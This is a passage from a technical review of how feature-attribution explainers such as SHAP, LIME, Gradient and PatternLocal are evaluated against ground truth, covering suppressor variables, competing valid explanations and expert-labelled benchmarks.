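They tested nine explainers, six of them on the tabular data. LORE derives rules from altered copies of a row, RISE hides random parts of the input, and T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series. Similarity adds up the credit that the explanation and the truth share, so 1 is perfect. KL divergence heavily penalizes an explanation that gives almost no credit to an important column, and lower is better.

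| Explainer | Table: similarity | Table: KL divergence | Silhouettes: similarity | Time series: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | 0.092 | 0.378 | – |
| LORE | 0.784 | 1.204 | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 1.983 | 0.380 | – |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 2.011 | 0.380 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 | 2.315 | 0.342 | 0.007 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 3.806 | 0.293 | 0.442 |
| RISE | – | – | 0.343 | 0.522 |
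| T-SHAP (Window) | – | – | – | 0.424 |
| T-SHAP (ROI) | – | – | – | 0.386 |

Gradient did best on the tabular data because it measures nearly the same thing as the ground truth. Lowering a column by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 times the slope, and Gradient reports the slope. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP instead compared each column's value with 0.

These can be very different questions. For example, a row with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.2 scores 0.616, just above the cutoff, and x₁ contributes 0.5 of that. But the sine curve is flat at its peak, so lowering x₁ by one step changes the score by only 0.00006, compared with 0.0037 for x₂ and 0.0019 for x₃.

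| Share of the credit | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower each column by 0.01 | 1% | 66% | 33% |
| Set each column to 0 | 81% | 13% | 6% |

A perfect answer to the second question would have a similarity of only 0.20 on this row, so the low scores for SHAP and its relatives are weak evidence that these methods misdescribe the network. The scores also need a baseline. On a row where every column is 0.5, giving all three columns equal credit would score about 0.76 if the network follows the formula, so averages around 0.6 are unimpressive under either definition.

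Rawal and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. Many measures alter a row, use the explanation to predict how the model's output will change, and score the explanation by the error. The best possible explainer by such a measure is the one that fits its numbers to the same alterations, so the choice of how to remove a feature can determine which explainer scores best. With random Gaussian alterations and squared error, the best explainer is LIME, which becomes the slope as the alterations shrink.

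The time-series results fit this pattern to some extent. RISE did best. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that it directly estimates the effect of hiding a segment, which is close to how they obtained the ground truth. Kernel SHAP also works by removal, but it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature and scored almost zero.

### One model, several true explanations

Even complete knowledge of a model may not settle which explanation is true. Suppose a lender approves every applicant in the loan table whose repayment score is at least 10, which amounts to requiring "high income or low debt". This rule can be written as f = x₁ OR x₂, where x₁ = 1 for a high income, x₂ = 1 for a low debt, and f is 1 unless both are 0. Applicant C has a high income and low debt, and the baseline applicant has neither.

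- **Shapley values:** If income comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and debt adds nothing. If debt comes first, it gets all the credit. The average is 0.5 each.
- **Minimal sufficient subsets:** These are the smallest sets of features that produce the same output by themselves. Income alone is enough, and so is debt alone, so there are two correct answers with one feature each.
- **Removing one feature at a time:** Without the high income, the low debt still secures approval, and the reverse is also true. Both features get 0.

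All three answers are accurate, but they answer different questions. Someone who wants to divide the credit fairly needs the first, and an applicant who wants to know what would have been enough needs the second. The third helps an applicant who is about to lose one advantage and wants to know whether the loss matters. XAI-Units avoids the double zero in its own OR test by dropping the usual rule and instead counting how many features would have to flip to change the output, then dividing the change equally among them.

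Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, made this argument with invented models that score reviews. One model returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. A review that calls a film both "good" and "nice" scores 0.7. The minimal sufficient subset is "nice" alone. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because the review would still have scored 0.6 without "nice". Camburu and colleagues regard both the subset and the Shapley values as true explanations of the prediction.

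Each kind of explanation leaves something out. Shapley values can't show whether a model needs both features or just one. If the lender required both a high income and a low debt, applicant C's Shapley values would still be 0.5 each, although removing either feature would now make the lender refuse C the loan. Minimal sufficient subsets distinguish the two rules but can omit features that cancel out. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that adds up opinions about a beer with an amazing appearance, a good smell and a bad taste. The smell and the taste cancel exactly, so the minimal subset contains only the words about appearance, even though the model used all three opinions.

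Camburu and colleagues note that earlier papers compared L2X and INVASE, which look for small sufficient sets, with SHAP on synthetic tasks as if all three had the same target. The correct answers for the two kinds of explanation happen to agree on those tasks, but the papers didn't mention this. Camburu and colleagues ask researchers to state which kind a method aims for, and suggest that users may learn more from both together. For applicant C, equal Shapley values and two single-feature subsets would together show that either advantage was enough.

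### Substitutes for reading the model

Most models in use are too complex for any of these methods except intervention. *TabSHAP* (2026) uses a second model's explanation as a stand-in for the truth about the first. This assumes that the two models rely on the same features and that the second explanation is correct. But models with similar accuracy can rely on different features. For example, only one of the two perfect loan models uses tax.

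Rawal and colleagues propose doing without a list of true features. Their measure, AXE, checks whether the columns an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output:

1. For each row, take the n columns with the largest attributions.
2. Find the k other rows that are most similar in those columns alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the row by a majority vote of its outputs for those neighbors.
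4. Report the share of rows for which the prediction was right.

AXE was tested on an attack that Slack and colleagues (2019) designed to fool LIME and SHAP. The attacking model decides every real case by race or gender. Both explainers query it with altered rows that are unrealistic, and it detects these rows and uses a harmless column to answer them. LIME or SHAP then reports the harmless column. In ten comparisons on three real datasets, AXE always scored explanations that named race or gender higher (0.955 to 1.000) than explanations that named the harmless column (0.680 to 0.765). Two measures that work by altering columns ranked the explanations correctly in 7 and 3 of the ten comparisons.

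The attack is an easy test for AXE because a single column determines nearly every real prediction, so neighbors that match on it almost always have the same output. The loan table is a harder test. In a large version of it, with the OR rule, n = 1 and k = 5, an explanation that named income for every applicant would score 0.75, and one that named shoe size would score about 0.70. Shoe size scores this high because three-quarters of applicants are approved, so a vote among random neighbors usually predicts approval. Rawal and colleagues say an uninformative explanation scores about 0.5, but that applies only when the model's two outputs are equally common.

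AXE also can't distinguish a feature from its copy. Payroll tax identifies exactly the same neighbors as income, so an explanation that named tax would score as well as one that named income, even if the model never used tax. Similarly, if another column in the table matched race exactly, an explanation that named that column instead of race would get a perfect score.

The problem follows from two of the principles that Rawal and colleagues set for any measure. One is that a score should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic rows. The other, as they put it in 2026, is that evaluation should reveal differences between models that make similar predictions but work differently. Two models that agree on every real row, such as the two loan models, differ only on unrealistic ones. AXE uses only real rows and the model's outputs for them, so it gives any explanation the same score for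 both models. AXE can distinguish models with similar predictions only where those predictions differ.

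## Is a feature true if it improves predictions but is unrelated to the outcome?

Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people, so a model that diagnoses the disease from blood pressure has to account for what is normal at the patient's age. Including age therefore improves the diagnosis, even though age is unrelated to the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use a case like this in *Explainable AI needs formalization* to question what it means for a model to base its decision on a feature.

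For example, suppose normal blood pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the disease adds 20. A 40-year-old with a reading of 140 is ill, because 120 is normal at that age, but an 80-year-old with the same reading is healthy. The model "blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100" gives 20 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one.

Age is a suppressor variable here, meaning that it is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by letting the model subtract noise from another feature. A redundant feature such as payroll tax, by contrast, carries information about the outcome. Model-based truth for the diagnosis includes both blood pressure and age, but a doctor asking what the disease is related to would want only blood pressure.

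### The best weights for two columns

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common explainers treat a suppressor in a table with two columns:

x₁ = y + n₁
x₂ = n₂

The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are Gaussian, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The label has no effect on x₂, but x₂ is a clue to the noise in x₁. Given x₂, the best estimate of n₁ is c(s₁/s₂)x₂, and subtracting this estimate from x₁ gives the best score for predicting the label:

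f(x) = x₁ − c(s₁/s₂)x₂

The ratio of the weights, w₂/w₁, is therefore −c·s₁/s₂. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is about −1.01. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, they are 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂, so the column unrelated to the label has the larger weight in absolute value. Including x₂ reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.288 and raises accuracy from 87% with x₁ alone to 97%, even though a model with x₂ alone could only guess.

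Wilming and colleagues also give an example in which the suppressor's weight is about twice the other feature's, and argue that keeping only the top-ranked features would not solve the problem. However, these weights depend on the units of the columns. If we rescale both columns to a standard deviation of 1, the suppressor's weight in the first example is only 53% of the other weight, and in this two-column setup it can never be the larger one. With more columns, a suppressor can still outrank a true feature, as one did in the image experiment described below.

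### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a rule that would exclude suppressors. An explainer has the statistical association property if it gives a feature nonzero importance only when that feature, taken by itself, is statistically associated with the outcome:

e_j ≠ 0 ⇒ x_j and y are dependent

An explainer can follow the rule and still leave out features that are associated with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues consider following it necessary, but not sufficient, for using attributions to check models, make discoveries or choose interventions.

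Wilming and colleagues showed that most of the explainers they studied lack it. The next table applies their analysis to the model above, for a row with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.7. Because x₂ is negative, noise has probably lowered x₁, so the model adds 0.71 and gives the row a score of 1.21.

| Explainer | Result for the suppressor x₂ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1.01 | The slope of a linear model is its weight |
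| LIME | Proportional to the weight | LIME fits a line to a model that is already linear |
| Marginal SHAP | 0.71 | The weight times the distance from the average |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from 0 | 0.71 | The weight times the distance from the starting point |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.34 | x₂ changes the expected score once x₁ is known |
| Permutation importance | Accuracy falls from 97% to 81% | Shuffling x₂ ruins the correction |
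| Counterfactual | Raise x₂ by 0.60 and lower x₁ by 0.60 | The nearest row on the decision boundary differs in both columns |
| Pattern and FIRM | 0 | The model's average output does not vary with x₂ |

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a row that would change the prediction. Pattern and FIRM are global explainers that measure how the model's output varies with each column across the data.

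Conditional SHAP also gives the suppressor, x₂, some credit, because it averages over both orders of adding the features. Adding x₂ first leaves the expected score at 0, but adding it after x₁ changes the expected score because x₂ shows how much of x₁ is noise. Here x₁ gets 0.87, compared with 0.50 from marginal SHAP.

The property also excludes some features that should count as true. In the XOR task, where the label depends on x₁x₂, neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the label by itself, so an explainer that correctly names both would violate the property. Haufe and colleagues suggest that explainers might help to discover complex interactions between unknown genes, but the property would rule out any gene that matters only in combination with others.

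Suppressors and the XOR columns both predict nothing alone but help in combination. They differ in how the data arose. The disease exists first and then affects blood pressure, whereas the XOR columns exist first and determine the label. This difference may be impossible to detect from the table. In the simplest example that Haufe and colleagues give, y and x₂ are independent and x₁ = y − x₂. A researcher could produce statistically identical data by drawing x₁ and x₂ with the right correlation and then computing y = x₁ + x₂. Data-based truth would include x₂ in the second case because the labeling formula uses it, even though x₂ is still unrelated to the label. The second case would be like a clinic defining the disease as a blood pressure at least 20 above normal for the patient's age. Age would then be part of the definition even if the disease were equally common at every age.

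Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors are also unlikely to be perfectly unrelated to the outcome, and they say it is unclear what the true importance of such a feature should be. If the disease were slightly more common among older people, the property would allow an explainer to give age any amount of credit, even if age improved predictions almost entirely through the correction to blood pressure.

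### Experiments with suppressors in images

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested explainers on 8 × 8 pixel images. The label affected two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners. A random distractor affected the upper left and upper right corners, so a model could use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left. Correlated noise covered the whole image. Only pixels that depended on the label counted as true features, so any credit an explainer gave to the right half counted as an error.

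The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regressions on them. At the highest strength, the models were almost perfectly accurate. The main score was the chance that an explainer ranks a true pixel above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The median scores of LIME and permutation importance leveled off at about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, while Pattern, FIRM and PatternNet, a version of Pattern for neural networks, came close to 1. In one dataset the researchers examined closely, permutation importance and LRP assigned much less importance to the lower left corner, which contained the signal without the distractor, than to the upper right, which contained the distractor without the signal.

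Pattern succeeds largely because of how the benchmark defines truth. The benchmark counts a pixel as true if it depends on the label, and Pattern measures the covariance between each pixel and the model's output. When the model predicts the label almost perfectly, these are nearly the same test. Measuring each pixel's covariance with the label could then produce a similar map without a model.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the experiment to nonlinear tasks. They trained models to classify images of 64 × 64 pixels containing T-shaped or L-shaped figures made of four blocks. Each dataset had 40,000 images, from one of four tasks:

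- **Linear:** a T appears near the top left or an L near the bottom right.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are in the same places, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
- **Rigid:** a T or an L appears at a random position and rotation.
- **XOR:** both shapes appear, each either bright or dark, and the label depends on whether they match.

The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighboring pixels similar, so the pixels beside a shape provide information about the background underneath it and act as suppressors. Clark and colleagues compared 16 explainers with four baselines that ignored the model: random numbers, the image itself, and the Sobel and Laplace edge-detection filters. They scored only images that every model suited to the task classified correctly.

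No explainer was consistently the best, and many often failed to clearly beat the baselines. Scores were usually lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise. On the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the explainers, although the models' average accuracy was at least 99.5%. The filter would produce the same map for an untrained model, so a high score in this benchmark doesn't show that a map explains the model. Low scores are also ambiguous. On the rigid task, explanations of a convolutional network scored much better than those of a simpler network, perhaps because the networks used different pixels.

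Suppressors may not account for all of the drop with smoothed noise. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes for each background so that the models reached at least 80% accuracy. In the rigid task, the shape had a weight of 0.575 in the image with independent noise but only 0.375 with smoothed noise, and the lower weight could also make the shape harder to locate. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) kept the weight at 0.2 in the XOR task while gradually replacing independent noise with smoothed noise. Every method's scores got worse except those of PatternLocal, which the paper introduces.

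The XOR task also shows the limits of the association property. Each shape is bright and dark equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues nevertheless write that their list of true pixels for this task matches the definition based on statistical association. The pixels belong on the list because the researchers used the shapes to define the classes.

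### Why deletion tests reward the suppressor

A common way to check whether a feature matters is to delete it and see whether accuracy falls. In the two-column example, setting x₂ to 0 reduces accuracy from 97% to 87%. Shuffling x₂ reduces it further, to 81%, because the model then subtracts unrelated noise. Retraining without x₂ also gives 87%. An explanation that names x₂, the suppressor, therefore does better on all of these tests than one that leaves it out.

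Wilming and colleagues argue that deletion tests are themselves explainers, because they score each feature by how much its removal harms the predictions. They show mathematically that a suppressor's score is above zero whenever the noise terms are correlated. Deletion therefore can't settle the dispute, because it confirms that the model uses x₂, which both sides accept, but not that x₂ is related to the outcome.

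### What the explanation is for

The argument for naming the suppressor is that the model uses it. If a clerk enters a 40-year-old patient's age as 80, the blood pressure model changes its diagnosis from ill to healthy. An explanation that assigned age no importance would be unfaithful to the model and would hide the cause of the error.

Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model uses age in the ordinary sense, because its output is statistically independent of age. If a patient grows 40 years older, normal blood pressure rises by 20 and the model subtracts 20 more, so the output stays the same. Those who say the model does use age are describing a different change, in which a clerk edits only the age in the table. The blood pressure entry then stays the same, so the output changes.

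Conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the model doesn't use, such as payroll tax in the loan table. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* gives the example of a linear model that predicts death within five years, trained without body mass index on data from 25,535 people. Marginal values gave body mass index no credit, while conditional values gave it some because it was correlated with features the model did use. The paper suggests that conditional values could help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers removed.

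Conditional values are meant to be true to the data, which is different from having the association property. The next table shows how the methods treat four kinds of feature in the blood pressure example.

| Feature | Used by the model | Related to the outcome | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Yes | Yes | Credit | Credit | Credit |
| Age | Yes | No | Credit | Credit | None |
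| An unused copy of blood pressure | No | Yes | None | Credit | Credit |
| Shoe size | No | No | None | None | None |

Marginal SHAP credits the features that the model uses, and Pattern credits those related to the outcome. Conditional SHAP credits both groups, so it can't distinguish a suppressor from an unused copy.

Developers debugging a model need to know about suppressors because errors in those columns cause wrong predictions. The model may also fail at a hospital where blood pressure rises less with age. But an attribution to a suppressor is easy to misread. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute such as sex to remove its influence from another column. Suppose men and women of equal ability get different average scores on a test. A model could use sex to correct the scores, and an auditor who saw only the attribution might conclude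 that the model favored one sex. Leaving sex out of the explanation would be no better, because the auditor would then have no reason to check whether the correction was accurate.

The association property is more useful for learning about the world. Wilming and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A clinician who sees that the model relies on sex may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease. An explanation that leaves out sex prevents this mistake, but it also hides that the marker's normal level depends on sex, which a researcher may want to know.

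**Choosing what to change.** Changing a suppressor can help a loan applicant who only wants a different decision from the model, but it can't help a patient avoid a disease. The association property doesn't identify useful treatments either. In the two-column example, changing x₁ wouldn't affect the label, because the label influences x₁ and not the reverse. Similarly, lowering blood pressure that a disease has raised doesn't cure the disease. Choosing a treatment requires knowledge of causes, which neither kind of attribution provides.

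Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused columns needs a list of every column the model uses. They argue that no single explanation can serve every purpose, and that researchers should define the question before they design an explainer. By that standard, a benchmark that counts suppressors as errors tests whether explainers find features related to the outcome, and an explainer can fail it while describing the model correctly.

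### Pattern and its successors

Haufe and other researchers introduced Pattern in 2014 for linear models. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the column and the model's output. In the two-column example, the suppressor gets

Cov(x₂, f) = c·s₁·s₂ − c(s₁/s₂)·s₂² = 0

while x₁ gets 1.29. The zero depends on the model making exactly the right correction. If training had produced x₁ − 0.5x₂ instead, the suppressor would get about 0.26, even though x₂ would still be unrelated to the label. This breaks the association property, but it is useful information, because it shows that the model's output still varies with x₂. For a linear model, a developer could look at the weight and the covariance together. A large weight with a covariance near zero would suggest that the model uses the column to cancel noise.

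PatternGAM extends the idea to generalized additive models. These models are easy to read, but a suppressor can have a nonzero curve in them, just as it can have a nonzero weight in a linear model. Haufe and colleagues report that PatternGAM and PatternLocal improve results on nonlinear benchmarks and that both have the association property under well-defined conditions.

PatternLocal explains single predictions in four steps:

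1. Use LIME or a similar explainer to fit a linear model around the row.
2. Take real training rows and give more weight to those closest to the row.
3. Compute the linear model's output for each of them.
4. Measure how each feature varies with that output, and use the result as its attribution.

Gjølbye and colleagues demonstrate PatternLocal on an XOR task with a suppressor. The label depends on whether two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign. The columns are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. The best score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. For a row with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the slopes for the three columns are 1, 2 and 1, so Gradient assigns x₃ the same importance as x₁. PatternLocal's values are proportional to 1, 2 and 0. This is the intended answer, but it still violates the association property as written, because x₁ and x₂ are also individually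 unrelated to the label.

The derivation is presented as holding for any weighting that depends only on distance, but it uses the correlations of the whole dataset, which is accurate only when the weighting covers most of the data. With a narrow Gaussian weighting, the columns are almost uncorrelated among the weighted rows, and PatternLocal's values become proportional to the slopes again, including the one for x₃. PatternLocal can therefore detect a suppressor only if the weighting extends beyond the immediate surroundings of a row.

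On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, except that the edge filters matched or beat it on the rigid task with smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues chose PatternLocal's settings, including the width of its weighting, by comparing its explanations with the true pixels on separate validation images. They tuned LIME the same way, but with fewer settings, and several other explainers had none. Users can't tune this way on real data, where the true pixels are unknown.

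They also tested PatternLocal on brain scans with artificial lesions. A convolutional network classified the lesions as compact or irregular, and the true features were the lesion pixels. In the next table, distance measures how far the attribution would have to move across the image to match the lesions, so lower is better. The last two columns count only attributions above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. PatternLocal and LIME assigned attribution to patches of neighboring pixels instead of single pixels. GradientSHAP approximates SHAP using the model's gradients.

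| Explainer | Distance | Share on lesions | Distance, above 0.9 | Share on lesions, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3% | 0.102 | 17% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 3% | 0.196 | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 11% | 0.166 | 46% |
| GradientSHAP | 0.102 | 10% | 0.158 | 45% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4% | 0.185 | 0% |

These results don't support Gjølbye and colleagues' conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods. When they counted all attributions, PatternLocal did worse than Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and even the Laplace filter. They argue that the 0.9 threshold is more realistic because people often consider only the most important regions. At that threshold, PatternLocal had the lowest distance, but the two slope-based methods still placed a much larger share of their attribution on the lesions, with wide variation between images.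 PatternLocal also needs training images that line up with one another, as brain scans do but ordinary photographs usually don't.

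## How do experts say which columns of a table matter?

To get a list of true features for a real table, researchers often ask experts in the field. The experts have to express their experience in a form that a program can compare with an attribution, such as a ranking, a level of importance for each column, or a yes or no.

### Three levels of importance in a paper factory

*Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure* (Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi, 2025) uses data from Koerber Tissue, a company that builds machines for making tissue paper. The machines unwind layers of raw paper, stack them, and press and glue them together while imprinting a pattern. The company tests each machine with different papers and settings and measures the product, which gives a table of more than 650 rows. The researchers trained neural networks to predict whether the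 product's bulk (roughly, how thick it is for its weight) was low, medium or high from 15 columns, and to predict its resistance from 17.

They then brought together experts in tissue production and analysts of machine data. The group had to agree on how important each column was for recognizing the product's bulk, and then do the same for resistance.

| Importance | For bulk | For resistance |
|---|---|---|
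| High | Product type; number of layers; regular or structured paper | The same three columns |
| Medium | Paper weight; process for joining layers; models of the two main machine parts; patterns on the top and bottom rolls | Paper weight; patterns on both rolls; paper strength lengthwise and crosswise; ratio of the two when dry |
| Low | Paper strength in both directions; their ratio; stretch in both directions; hardness of the top roll | Stretch in both directions; paper thickness; hardness of both rolls; process for joining layers; models of the two main machine parts |

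The researchers asked how "critical and informative" each column could be, which combines the questions of whether a column helps predict resistance and whether it affects resistance. Product type might predict resistance very well because a factory uses stronger paper for some products, even though the label doesn't make the paper stronger. An expert would rate product type high when thinking about prediction but might not when thinking about causes.

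An explainer ranks the columns, so Alfeo and colleagues split each ranking into levels of the same sizes as the experts' levels. For bulk, the top three columns counted as high, the next six as medium and the last six as low. The score was the share of columns whose level matched the one the experts gave them.

This rule avoids having to decide how large an attribution must be to count as "high", but it gives the explainer the number of columns in each level. An explainer also can't misplace just one column, because putting one too high pushes another down, so the best imperfect score for bulk is 13 out of 15, or 87%. An explainer gets that score whether it swaps the number of layers with paper weight, which the experts put one level lower, or with the hardness of the top roll, which they put at the bottom.

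A random ranking puts a column in the right level with a probability equal to that level's share of the columns. The expected score is the sum of the squared shares:

bulk: (3² + 6² + 6²) / 15² = 36%

resistance: (3² + 6² + 8²) / 17² = 38%

Scores also vary a lot by chance because there are so few columns. A random ranking for bulk would get at least 9 of the 15 columns right about 5% of the time, so a single ranking that scored 50% would be weak evidence of any agreement with the experts.

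### What the factory scores show

Alfeo and colleagues compared SHAP with BoCSoR, their own global measure. BoCSoR takes rows close to the network's boundary between two classes. For each row, it finds a similar point that the network puts in the other class, then resets one column at a time to the row's value. A column's importance is how often resetting it alone returns the point to the row's class.

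The researchers scored a separate ranking for each of the three bulk classes and three resistance classes. BoCSoR matched the experts better than SHAP did for two of the bulk classes and all of the resistance classes, with both settings the researchers tried. They call both explainers' results on bulk good, but don't compare them with chance.

The researchers were testing their own method, and the company that supplied the data partly funded the work. The difference between the explainers may also be due to only a few columns. On five public tables, the two explainers ranked columns similarly, scoring from 0.82 to 0.96 on a measure that equals 1 for identical rankings. In the factory test, swapping two columns across a cutoff changes the bulk score by 13 percentage points.

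Both explainers did slightly worse on resistance. Alfeo and colleagues attribute this partly to the network, whose average F1 score was 0.71 for resistance and 0.82 for bulk. That is plausible, but the experts may also know less about what determines resistance, and the score can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The way the researchers prepared the data may also have affected the results. Six of the columns, including product type and the machine models, contain categories, and the researchers split each of these into several yes-or-no columns before training. The experts rated the original columns, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers recombined the split ones. If they added up the importance of the split columns, original columns with many categories would tend to rise in the ranking. This would improve agreement with the experts on bulk, where they rated all six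 columns medium or high, and reduce it on resistance, where they rated three of them low.

### Plausible zones of a spectrum

Experts can also sort features by whether they could plausibly matter. *Spectral Model Explainer* (Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues, 2026) did this for spectra, which record how much radiation a sample gives off at each of several hundred energies. Chemical elements produce peaks at known energies, so a chemist can tell which part of a spectrum belongs to calcium and which to iron.

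The researchers used eight real datasets, with tasks such as authenticating banknotes and detecting adulterated milk. They divided the spectra in each dataset into 9 to 22 zones. They marked a zone as plausible if they expected it to contain a useful signal, and as non-plausible if it was mostly background. They based these judgments on standard handbooks and their knowledge of the samples and instruments.

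Their explainer, SMX, replaces the values in one zone with typical ones and ranks the zones by how far this moves the predictions. SHAP and permutation importance rank single energies, so the researchers converted those rankings to zones by placing each zone where its highest-ranked energy appeared. For each k, they then calculated the share of the top k zones that were plausible, and they compared the areas under the resulting curves. SMX did significantly better than SHAP on two of the three kinds of model, and better than permutation importance on one. The other comparisons showed no significant difference.

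High scores are easy to get because 97 of the 121 zones in the eight datasets are marked as plausible. A random ranking of zones would therefore score about 80% at any depth.

SHAP also starts at a disadvantage. In the banknote data, background makes up only 3 of the 15 zones but covers about 64% of the energies. A random ranking of zones would therefore put background first 20% of the time, compared with about 64% for a random ranking of energies. SMX divides each zone's effect by the number of energies in it, which pushes wide background zones further down. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that SMX works within zones defined by experts, so its score partly reflects the quality of those zones as well as that of the explanation.

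A plausible zone may have little to do with the task. One dataset classifies soils as more or less fertile, using a laboratory measure based on calcium, magnesium, potassium and acidity. Fifteen of its 20 zones are plausible, including those for chromium and copper. SMX, SHAP and two other explainers all ranked calcium first for one model, which makes chemical sense, but they would have received the same credit for ranking copper first. The researchers also made an artificial dataset in which they deliberately gave one peak about the same height in both classes, but they still marked its zone as plausible.

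Some of the models had learned very little. The neural network for sediments classified only 50% of the test samples correctly, and the network for one of the soil datasets only 44%. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that explanations of such models tend to confuse background with real signals, whichever explainer produces them, and recommend checking a model's accuracy before explaining it. Their own statistical comparisons still include these two networks.

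### One list for the table or one for each row

The factory levels and the spectral zones apply to a whole dataset, so they suit global explanations. To judge a local explanation, experts may need to say which columns matter in one row. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, used row-level lists of this kind for fraud.

Their records come from *Open ERP System Data For Occupational Fraud Detection* (2022). Players in a business game ran a simulated production company, and some committed fraud. They used the kind of software that real companies use to record purchases, stock and payments. In each fraudulent record, every field is marked 1 if auditing experts consider it a sign of the fraud and 0 otherwise. An inflated invoice might have a 1 for the price and a theft of materials a 1 for the quantity, so a single ranking of the columns for the whole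 table could not be right for both.

Tritscher and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce 32,337 normal records. The network flags any record that it reproduces badly. The researchers then compared explanations of 86 fraud cases with the experts' marks.

The experts marked everything suspicious about a record, but a detector may need only one suspicious field to flag it. Tritscher and colleagues therefore used the area under the ROC curve, which they say emphasizes the top of the ranking, along with cosine similarity, which measures agreement with the full list. These measures only partly solve the problem, because a correct explanation can still score low. If the experts mark four of a record's ten fields and the detector uses only one of the four, an explanation that correctly gives that field all the credit would have an area under the curve of only 0.63, where guessing gives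 0.5, and a cosine similarity of 0.5.

Tritscher and colleagues wanted an accurate detector, because a mismatch could come from a poor detector rather than from the explanation. They used the second most accurate one because the most accurate made erratic decisions. An earlier experiment on the same data, *Towards Explainable Occupational Fraud Detection* (2022), had found that good detection doesn't necessarily come with good explanations.

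### Replacing the experts with their documents

Marking individual rows takes a lot of work. Jadhav, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation*, look for misinformation in companies' financial statements. Earlier work in the project had relied on explanations that people wrote by hand. The researchers replaced these with automatic ones, arguing that the manual work took too much effort and time and was too subjective. They had 11,460 statements from 2,292 Indian companies, each with 42 financial variables, and the auditors' report on each statement. Their procedure builds a list of true features from the report:

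1. Two language models read the report, and the program keeps the sentences that both classify as criticism of the company's accounts.
2. The program compares the words in each sentence with the names of categories in XBRL, a standard vocabulary for financial reporting.
3. If a matching category is not one of the 42 variables, the program moves up to the nearest broader category that is.
4. The variables from all the sentences together form the list.

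For example, one auditor wrote that a company had not worked out what it owed in disputed income tax and sales tax cases. The program matched this sentence to a category for sales tax payable and then moved up to "total current liabilities".

These lists have an advantage because the auditors were experts who examined the accounts without seeing any explainer's output. But the auditors were not saying which variables make a statement look unusual. The procedure is also still partly subjective, because the researchers had to decide how similar the words must be and when a broader category is close enough.

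Jadhav and colleagues tested five explainers on 20 companies that a regression model had flagged, but scored the explainers on only seven of those companies. They dropped a company if the two language models had not agreed on any criticism, or if none of the explainers had named a variable on that company's list. Dropping companies for the second reason raises the average scores, because every explainer would have scored zero on them.

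The best explainer, which uses random trees to isolate unusual rows, had an average precision of 0.25. SHAP and LIME each had 0.11, which is no better than chance. The seven lists contain between 3 and 9 of the 42 variables, so five variables picked at random would have an average precision of about 0.12. These low scores are weak evidence against SHAP and LIME, however, because the researchers used them to explain a separate model trained on the automatic labels, not the model that had flagged the companies.

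Simulating data is another way to avoid the manual work. *Data Generation for Explainable Occupational Fraud Detection* (2024) describes the general lack of true explanations as an obstacle to progress in fraud detection, so it simulates company data with the explanations built in.

### Before or after seeing the output

Experts can name the important features in advance or react to what a system shows them. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (2023) compared explanations of models trained on medical records with predictors that experts had suggested. In one comparison, SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method for neural networks, each ranked at least three of the suggested predictors among their top features, while a regression ranked only one among its top features.

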